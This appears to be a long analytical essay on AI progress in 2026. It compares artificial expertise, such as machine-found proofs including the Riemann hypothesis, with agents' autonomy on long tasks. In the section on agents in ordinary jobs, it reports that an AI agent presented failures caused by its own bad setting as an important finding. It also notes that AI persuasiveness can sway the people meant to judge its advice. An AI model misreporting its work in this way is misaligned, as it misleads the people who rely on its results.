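The error rate may only appear to fall because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent succeeds at 70% of one-hour tasks. At eight hours, nearly all its successes are on easy tasks, so extending the length to nine hours reduces the overall success rate by only about a tenth. On a graph of success rate against task length, the agent would appear to become more reliable as it works, even though its chance of failing each hour stays constant on both kinds of task.

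Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this kind of curve can't show how the error rate changes during a task, even with perfect data, and uses repeated runs instead. If errors occur at a constant rate, succeeding twice at a ten-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a twenty-hour task. If errors become rarer as a task goes on, two ten-hour runs are riskier than one twenty-hour run, so a single task with the same chance of success as the two runs would be longer than twenty hours. For the five leading models in an older release of METR's data, Zhao found that the equivalent single task was less than twice as long, which is evidence against a falling error rate. That result rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in a newer release it depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

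*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, another forum post, offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve a chain of errors. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like an opponent's rating in chess, and fits the data about as well. If agents fail long tasks because small slips accumulate, greater expertise won't help much and the expert-first order could last for years. But if they fail because long tasks tend to contain harder steps, every gain in expertise also lets agents complete longer tasks.

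### Learning on the job

People also get better at a job while doing it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that AI systems' inability to do this limits them as workers more than any lack of intelligence. An employer can't coach a language model like a new employee, because the model's abilities stay roughly where its training left them. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has never played either. No student would learn to play this way, even if the teacher kept improving the instructions.

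This limitation affects an artificial expert much less than an autonomous agent. A toxicologist can describe a puzzling liver result in one message and get a useful reply from a model that has no information about her laboratory, but a system running the laboratory for a year would have to learn which instrument drifts and whose notes to trust.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models improve with practice by having them repeatedly play the opening segment of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game, and take notes as they went. The segment has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found no improvement over as many as 30 playthroughs. The models kept using similar decks of cards when they should have been experimenting. They also took on 2.1 points of "fatigue"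 (damage that ends a game day early) per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A guide containing an experienced player's advice helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

The results changed within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning by comparing a model's best result after eight practice games with its best result when it must score immediately. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* then reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The comparison with people is rough because Epoch's human players knew that their early games didn't count, which may exaggerate how much they learned.

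This is evidence against the absolute claim that language models can't learn on the job. Patel's description still fits part of what happened, since the models learned by writing notes and reading them later. Auditors of the July version had found contradictions that agents never corrected and notes full of irrelevant anecdotes. Ten games amount to perhaps 30 hours of human play, while a job lasts years, which is long enough for bad notes to do a lot of damage.

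The software that runs a model can supply much of its memory, so what looks like a limit of the model can be a limit of the software. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that puts AI systems into unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software, as the programmer Simon Willison reported, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The second run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first.

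Others doubt that notes will ever be enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that any agent will always need to update its picture of the world, because the world is so much more complicated than the agent. If they are right, an agent that stops learning when its training ends will fall behind in any job that keeps changing.

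### Why autonomy might keep pace

Developers train experts and agents with much the same methods, often in the same model. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra (2026) includes an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on that model. A company that improves the expert therefore also gives its agents a better model. Software tests reward long pieces of work as well as short ones. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), a benchmark for learning over very long runs, covers 134 realistic tasks and reports that such learning follows a scaling law, meaning that it improves in a regular way.

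Many jobs, such as bookkeeping, also call for reliability more than brilliance. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, describes how coding agents became part of his daily work in November 2025. Before then, he had to correct them so often that they didn't clearly save time, but with Claude Opus 4.5 the result was generally right the first time. Companies will pay for this sort of delegation, for the reasons Gwern gave, so developers have a strong incentive to work on it.

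Reliability has been hard to achieve, which weakens this case for mediocre but autonomous generalists arriving early. In *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, which sells AI training data, agents go through clients' records and prepare their tax work. An attempt passes if it earns 95% of the available marks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. The model that almost completely mastered ARC-AGI-3 would be a poor choice for unsupervised tax work.

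Teams of agents might correct this by checking one another. In Ord's original model, the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so a checker that catches 90% of fatal errors in time to fix them would extend a 40-hour horizon to 400 hours. That assumes the checker doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the worker, and copies of one model probably do. If both would miss the same 40% of errors, and the checker catches 90% of the others, it catches 54% overall and the horizon grows to only about 87 hours. A calculation is also much easier to check than a decision to abandon a product. Teams should therefore help most with verifiable tasks, where single agents are already strongest.

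### A different kind of machine

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, disagrees with the assumption behind all these arguments that autonomous AGI will grow out of language models. His demanding standard for AGI is an AI that can write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no human help. Byrnes writes that if people were like current AI, they could manage narrow parts of a company, but angels would have to keep stepping in to hand out tasks and keep the project on course. He expects language models to always need this kind of help, whatever training or software anyone adds.

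His evidence that something better exists is the human brain. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with one brain design, which has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People can change occupations without a new brain design, and someone operating an unfamiliar robot improves within hours. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm remains to be discovered. He concedes that hugely profitable ideas rarely go unnoticed for long, but gives exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases.

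Such a system would arrive abruptly. Byrnes guesses that training it would take something like one gaming graphics card, and that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. He puts AGI at "probably 5–25 years" away. On this view, artificial experts come first, and an autonomous AGI that derives little from them follows, perhaps much later and with little warning.

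The brain shows that such an algorithm is possible, but language models might still reach the same abilities in a clumsier way. Byrnes says in the post that he believes they can't, without giving an argument.

Evidence from 2026 offers a good reply to Byrnes's claim that people can figure out an unfamiliar situation from a little experience and language models can't. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline in the benchmark's unfamiliar environments. On Epoch's board game, models showed almost no learning in July but a good deal by the end of the year, with no known switch to a different kind of AI. Byrnes also expected language models to help in the search for a new kind of AI only in the way that earlier research tools did. But Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling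 the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Even if Byrnes is right that autonomous AGI needs a new algorithm, help on that scale could let researchers find it sooner and shorten the interval between artificial experts and autonomous AGI.

But these tests are bounded. Games have rules and a score, while a company's founders have to decide what would count as success. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers "No", based on early evidence. So the record is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't learn new things in use, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they can't run ambitious projects alone, and Byrnes could still be right about the latter.

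### What each cause predicts

Several of these causes could operate together. All of them fit the broad fact that AI answers hard questions better than it runs long projects, but their more specific predictions differ.

| Cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap rewards for verifiable tasks | Long software projects advance along with proofs, while management and research judgement lag | Equally fast gains where no program can score the work |
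| Scarce records of long projects | Agents improve sharply in an occupation once developers obtain full records of its projects | Such records make little difference |
| Moravec's paradox | Physical work and reading people lag behind, but scheduling and planning don't | Robots and planners improve at the same pace |
| Compounding errors | Success falls as a task gets longer, even when no step gets harder | Only the hardest step matters |
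| No learning on the job | An agent's hundredth day of work is no better than its first | Steady improvement over months in a real job |
| Shared training of experts and agents | Time horizons grow whenever expert scores rise | Expert scores keep rising while horizons stall |
| Teams that check one another | Teams of different models outlast teams of copies | Adding checkers barely lengthens the horizon |
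| Byrnes's missing algorithm | Language models stall at ambitious projects, and a different system then passes them quickly | A language model founds and runs a large company unaided |

METR's usual data can't separate some of these, because each task appears at only one length. *How to game the METR plot* also points out that the early data were thin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours and none that took two to four, so its success rate didn't fall smoothly as tasks got longer.

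A better experiment would vary the length of one task and hold its difficulty fixed, as Zhao recommends. Suppose an agent has to reconcile a set of equally difficult ledgers and succeeds only if every ledger is right at the end. It succeeds with 10 ledgers 99% of the time. If errors compound at a constant rate, it should succeed with 100 ledgers about 90% of the time and with 1,000 about 37% of the time. If long tasks are hard mainly because they contain harder steps, it should do much better than 37%, since the thousandth ledger is no harder than the first. If it learns as it works, its mistakes should cluster in the early ledgers.

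## How expert is AI at the end of 2026?

AI became expert in mathematics before most other subjects, as we would expect if expertise comes early where a computer can check the rewards. The change took little more than two years. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI has also beaten specialists in a few fields far from mathematics, but the evidence there is weaker.

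### From set questions to open problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard math problems with known answers. When Epoch launched its hardest set, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* traces that score to 97.6% in the accompanying table. The technology site QbitAI reported that Astra had also solved the last problem no AI had managed, and that Epoch had declared the set saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart.

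A benchmark of this kind shows that a model can reach a known answer. Research also requires a proof that other mathematicians accept, and models were still much less reliable at that in June. A team of mathematicians collected ten research problems for a test called First Proof and paid experts to grade the answers. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best system solved six or seven. The count is uncertain because proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws passed, and some answers were borderline. The best system used ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which solved four or five on its own, and let it consult a "council" of other companies' models when it got stuck. In one case, the AI carried out a strategy that the problem's authors had considered but found too tedious to pursue. The models also produced a lot of garbage, which the graders had to read.

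Some mathematicians had already changed their minds. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, wrote in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that the model had produced PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him. Around the start of August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that each solution had cost less than $2,000 at OpenAI's usual prices, and that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

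OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and on 6 October published papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts the results. Some came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 4,000 posed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published a result | 372 | 9% |
| The model solved the whole problem | about 234 | 6% |
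| The model solved special cases | about 100 | 2.5% |
| The result has a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |

A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem solved in full. Even $17,000 is a small part of a mathematician's annual salary. The 6% success rate isn't comparable to a student's exam score, because these were problems that specialists had published and failed to solve.

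People chose the problems and supplied the literature, but contributed little else before the proofs appeared. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics. Nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Some of the papers also rely on one another. For example, the 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release.

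### A faster way through logic puzzles

Later in October, AI overturned an assumption computer scientists had used for decades about a type of puzzle called 3-SAT. Suppose a host is deciding which of 100 people to invite, subject to rules such as "Ann comes, or Ben stays away, or Cora comes". Each rule lists three conditions, and at least one of them must hold. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible guest lists, far too many to try one by one. The best earlier algorithms cut the work to about 1.31¹⁰⁰ steps, or a few hundred billion, but each extra person still multiplied the number of steps by 1.31.

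According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, some such multiplier larger than 1 would remain however clever the algorithm. The new algorithm runs in 2^o(*n*) steps for *n* guests, where o(*n*) grows more slowly than *n*, so the average multiplier per guest falls towards 1 as the list gets longer. The work can still grow faster than any fixed power of *n*, so the refutation doesn't settle whether P equals NP, the bigger question of whether puzzles like this have a truly fast solution.

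OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October with a Lean proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Of the major results of 2026, this is the clearest case in which no person supplied the central idea. People still did part of the work of simplifying the argument and tracing the many published results that had assumed the hypothesis.

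### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which can be divided only by themselves and 1. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they get rarer as numbers get larger (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). A formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a very tight limit on how far the estimate can be from the true count.

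The limit depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1 on the horizontal axis, and Riemann's hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at ½. Before October 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. A paper in OpenAI's October release proved there are none beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8, which excludes them from a quarter of the strip. This result took more than the standard three-hour procedure.

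The difference between the two theorems is large. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below *x* = 10²⁴. Leaving out smaller factors, the October result limits the error in the estimate of that count to *x*^(7/8), which is 10²¹, or about one prime in 18. The full hypothesis lowers that limit to √*x*, which is 10¹², or about one prime in 18 billion.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis and of a generalisation of it. The release was 17 million lines of Lean with no paper that a person could read. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

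1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

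None of this required anyone to understand the argument. An artificial expert, as defined at the start, relies on people to check its answers, but in mathematics computers now do most of the checking. People's main remaining task is to make sure that the formal statement means what it should, and AI is starting to do that too. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released Lean proofs about VP and VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that the match between its formal and informal statements "was judged only by AI readers", as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports.

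Alpöge himself did a great deal of mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length. In it, he says he planned to combine two different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the real problem that resembled it. He writes, "Then Claude began to leave me in awe." An older proof of a related theorem counts certain points several times over, and there is no obvious way to do this with whole numbers. The plan was to imitate the repeated counting with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum of X terms, a length that Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

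Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, rightly objects to people who credit the AI alone. His view that current AI could not have proved the theorem by itself is harder to support, because nobody has published a comparison in which a model attempted the same problem without help from someone of Alpöge's ability. The 3-SAT algorithm shows at least that a model from the same company could find a central idea unaided.

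The proof also weakens the older objection that AI companies pick famous problems that happen to be easy for machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that for decades people had been naming this problem as the one to watch.

Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof than to check it, and they don't yet fully know why the hypothesis is true. By 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who repeated the checks, has drafted a 265-page guide with help from three companies' models. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the guide still reduces the main step to 13 statements that it doesn't prove.

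### Trying many ideas, or having a good one

The best attempt to describe what kind of mathematics AI does well came before most of these results. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) looked at the ten problems OpenAI had solved by August. He hadn't necessarily expected to see one of them, about how networks split into triangle-free parts, solved in his lifetime. But he noticed that nearly all of AI's most famous successes were counterexamples, single objects that show a general statement is false. Its best proofs that something is always true were mostly less striking.

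Gowers guesses that because models certainly have wide knowledge and enormous speed, they should do best on problems where the right method is to try many fairly ordinary ideas until one works. This fits the reaction of experts, who are amazed at first, then look more closely and decide that a suitable specialist could have found the argument with a small hint. Gowers rejects the explanation that models are suited to finding objects with a given property, because nearly all research involves such searches, including the search for a useful intermediate step in a proof.

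Gowers found that GPT-5.6 Pro lacked a "nose" for whether an approach is getting anywhere. It would respond that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times with no progress. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* summarises his two explanations. First, published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models have hardly any record of people abandoning a bad idea. Second, a machine fast enough to try everything has little need to learn what to skip. The shortage of records in the first explanation also makes it hard to train models to run long projects.

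On 12 August, the day his post appeared, *Scientific American* published Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, which explained that Claude had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis but hadn't proved the hypothesis itself. The proof came 100 days later.

The earlier pattern of counterexamples has weakened. Only 78 of the 372 October results were counterexamples, and the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about every relevant zero, so a single example can't prove it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis fits the older pattern, since one algorithm was enough to disprove the general claim.

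His deeper guess has held up better. Trying 4,000 problems and solving a few hundred cheaply fits the style he described, and the October paper on the zeta function presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Alpöge supplied the sense of direction early in the Riemann proof. He works for the company that makes Claude, but if his account is right, the length of the chain is harder to explain as luck after many attempts.

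Gowers said he would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method unlike anything he had considered trying. It is unclear whether the Riemann proof qualifies. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that such a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. That suggests a connection, but someone will have to read the proof to judge how surprising it is.

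### Outside mathematics

Williams also suggests that this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in number theory but struggle to plan a wedding. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the physicist Adam Frank (2026) takes a similar view of science. He argues that mathematics consists of applying formal rules step by step, like chess, while the other sciences advance by experiment. In his view, a machine can help design an experiment but can't predict its result.

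The comparison with chess explains too little, since the Riemann hypothesis had the same formal rules for 167 years and nobody could prove it. The point about experiments is better, but AlphaFold shows that an AI can sometimes predict the result of a measurement that nobody has given it. It did this in a 2020 contest where competitors received only the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out but not published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a typical error along the protein's backbone of about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method was off by nearly three. AlphaFold had learned from some 170,000 structures determined by experiment over several decades. Most sciences have no such collection, and Frank's objection still largely holds for them.

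Physicists have long had trouble defining the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles and most of the forces between them, on a grid of separate points instead of in continuous space. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, supplied a strategy, and Astra then led the detailed proof, parts of which are in Lean. VentureBeat reports that Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, another physicist at OpenAI, used Astra to write an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity. Other physicists dispute the proposal. Lean could at best confirm that its conclusions follow from its assumptions, which may not describe the world.

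AI has beaten specialists at persuasion, an intellectual skill about as far from formal proof as any. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June 2026 by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate money. The donations are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers would be. As in mathematics, developers and researchers can measure success, because each conversation produces a result within minutes. Persuasiveness is also an awkward skill for an adviser to have, because the person it persuades may be the one who is supposed to judge its advice.

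A model's errors matter more in fields where its answers can't be checked quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, asks models factual questions and measures how often a model that doesn't produce the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's previous leading model. A mathematician can discard a false proof when Lean rejects it, but a doctor or lawyer has to recognise a confident false statement without such help. An AI with as much knowledge as a specialist may therefore be less useful than the specialist in those fields.

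Leading models also have different relative strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), published in May, compared each model's scores in software engineering and mathematics with its general ability. Claude models did better at software than their general ability would predict, and worse at mathematics. Because the measure is relative to other models, this implies that some of Anthropic's rivals have had models that were relatively stronger at mathematics than at software. These differences are small compared with the general rate of improvement, since a Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis six months later.

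### The experts are general models

Asking whether artificial experts or autonomous AGI will come first suggests that they are different kinds of machine. AlphaFold is clearly an artificial expert. If someone ran it in a loop with a budget, it would only predict more protein structures. Drexler's bounded services were meant to be much like it. A world full of such systems could have had superhuman expertise in a hundred fields but no system that could run a company.

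Most of the leading AI experts of 2026 are general models. OpenAI describes Astra as the best model available for mathematics, science, software engineering, cybersecurity, browsing, computer use and professional work. Artificial Analysis, which has no stake in the claim, ranked it first on a test of automating business tasks, with a score of 69%. Claude, which worked on the Riemann hypothesis, is also a coding agent.

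Expert AI systems already have some of the abilities of an agent. Howlett explains that a basic language model given an unsolved problem tends to reject it as too hard or make up a solution, so developers use other models to check its work and push it to continue. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro consists of several models working together in this way. An agent on a long project also needs to persist, criticize its own work and try again after a failure. Some of the effort that made AI expert in mathematics has therefore gone into abilities that autonomy requires, though in mathematics the AI can do all its work inside the computer.

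Artificial experts arrived before autonomous AGI, but the most capable of them can also act as agents, so they cannot spread through hospitals and universities while research on agents stands still. A hospital that uses Astra to interpret its liver tests could also tell it to reduce deaths from heart disease, giving it a budget and no further instructions. Astra would start work at once, although it is unclear how far it would get before making a serious mistake.

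## How much can AI do on its own at the end of 2026?

How far Astra would get with the hospital's budget depends mostly on how clearly someone has defined the work. The best agents now succeed about half the time at self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person a week. But agents succeed slightly less than half the time at the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. Epoch AI tried agents on its employees' assignments and would have rejected or revised everything the agents turned in.

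### A week of software work

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures a time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, a program scores the attempts, and METR fits a curve of this kind:

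P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the task's length, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *H* is 40 hours and the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, consistent with METR's earlier results. Then *b* is about 0.86, and the agent completes an eight-hour task 80% of the time and a month-long task of 160 hours about 23% of the time.

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A very long run also doesn't prove that an agent has a long horizon. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a coding task on which an AI worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. That task came from a benchmark on which the best model solved 56% of the problems.

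A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even near its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who ran it again after a failure would therefore often get another failure.

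By spring 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones to the suite. According to a report in The Information, summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models now have a time horizon of about a working week, and the longest horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is still about a tenfold increase a year.

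The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than their length. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and even the measured times in the old one vary a lot from person to person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the calculation with that uncertainty included. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92.

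Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. This weakens the evidence from the early part of the trend but supports the recent part, because above half an hour difficulty does rise steadily with each doubling of task length.

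A more damaging criticism is that models may have seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training, which would make their horizons look longer than they are. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* estimates that nearly two thirds of the tasks from one of the older suite's main collections carried some risk of this contamination. For about a third, the solutions were available in training data.

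The horizon of a working week applies only to certain kinds of work. In a January note about the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that horizons were similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

### Work that no program can score

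METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already used a collection of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

Designing an evaluation is a good test of autonomy because nobody can say in advance what the right answer looks like. The designer has to find a question that matters, guess how a model might game it, and predict whether the results will be informative. It can take months to discover that an evaluation was pointless. Scoring an argument is a smaller job that uses some of the same skill, since the scorer must recognise a weak idea without experimental evidence.

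The models are improving at this too. Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". An evaluation can presumably meet a minimum standard and still not be worth a research group's time. METR has only a few such tasks, so the trend is uncertain. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends in hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

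Work that AI companies' own staff delegate to AI is another source of evidence. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. A second OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, showed how often such delegation worked. The success rates in the first two rows below come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

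| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last two rows are rough estimates, made by fitting METR's curve to the two success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths. The 80% figures are the least certain because they are for tasks much shorter than any in the table. The estimates suggest that in seven months, the length of task at which agents succeed half the time more than doubled, while the length at which they succeed 80% of the time hardly changed. The success rates alone don't show this difference.

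OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the improvement may come from choosing better tasks. The agents' results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Evidently a change deep inside a large company's software is much harder than a self-contained programming task.

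Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, weighted by human working time, up from less than 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that figure. The figure measures how much work the company is willing to hand over, which can rise quickly even if Claude still needs supervision.

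### Agents in ordinary jobs

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version of Epoch's test of AI models on its own employees' work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

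In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff graded AI models' work against a rubric of what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short when Hong repeated the exercise in November.

The models tended to satisfy the easier items, so 65% doesn't mean they are two thirds of the way to automation. For example, they could suggest promising research directions and then fail to turn one into a workable experiment. In a pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The correct items in the report would have made this false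 finding harder to spot.

Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart crammed with too much information, where a human designer made a simple one. Hong and colleagues point out that every piece of work in the test would have been sent back for revision or rejected if an employee had submitted it. An expert has to spend time finding the faults before the work can be sent back.

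The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

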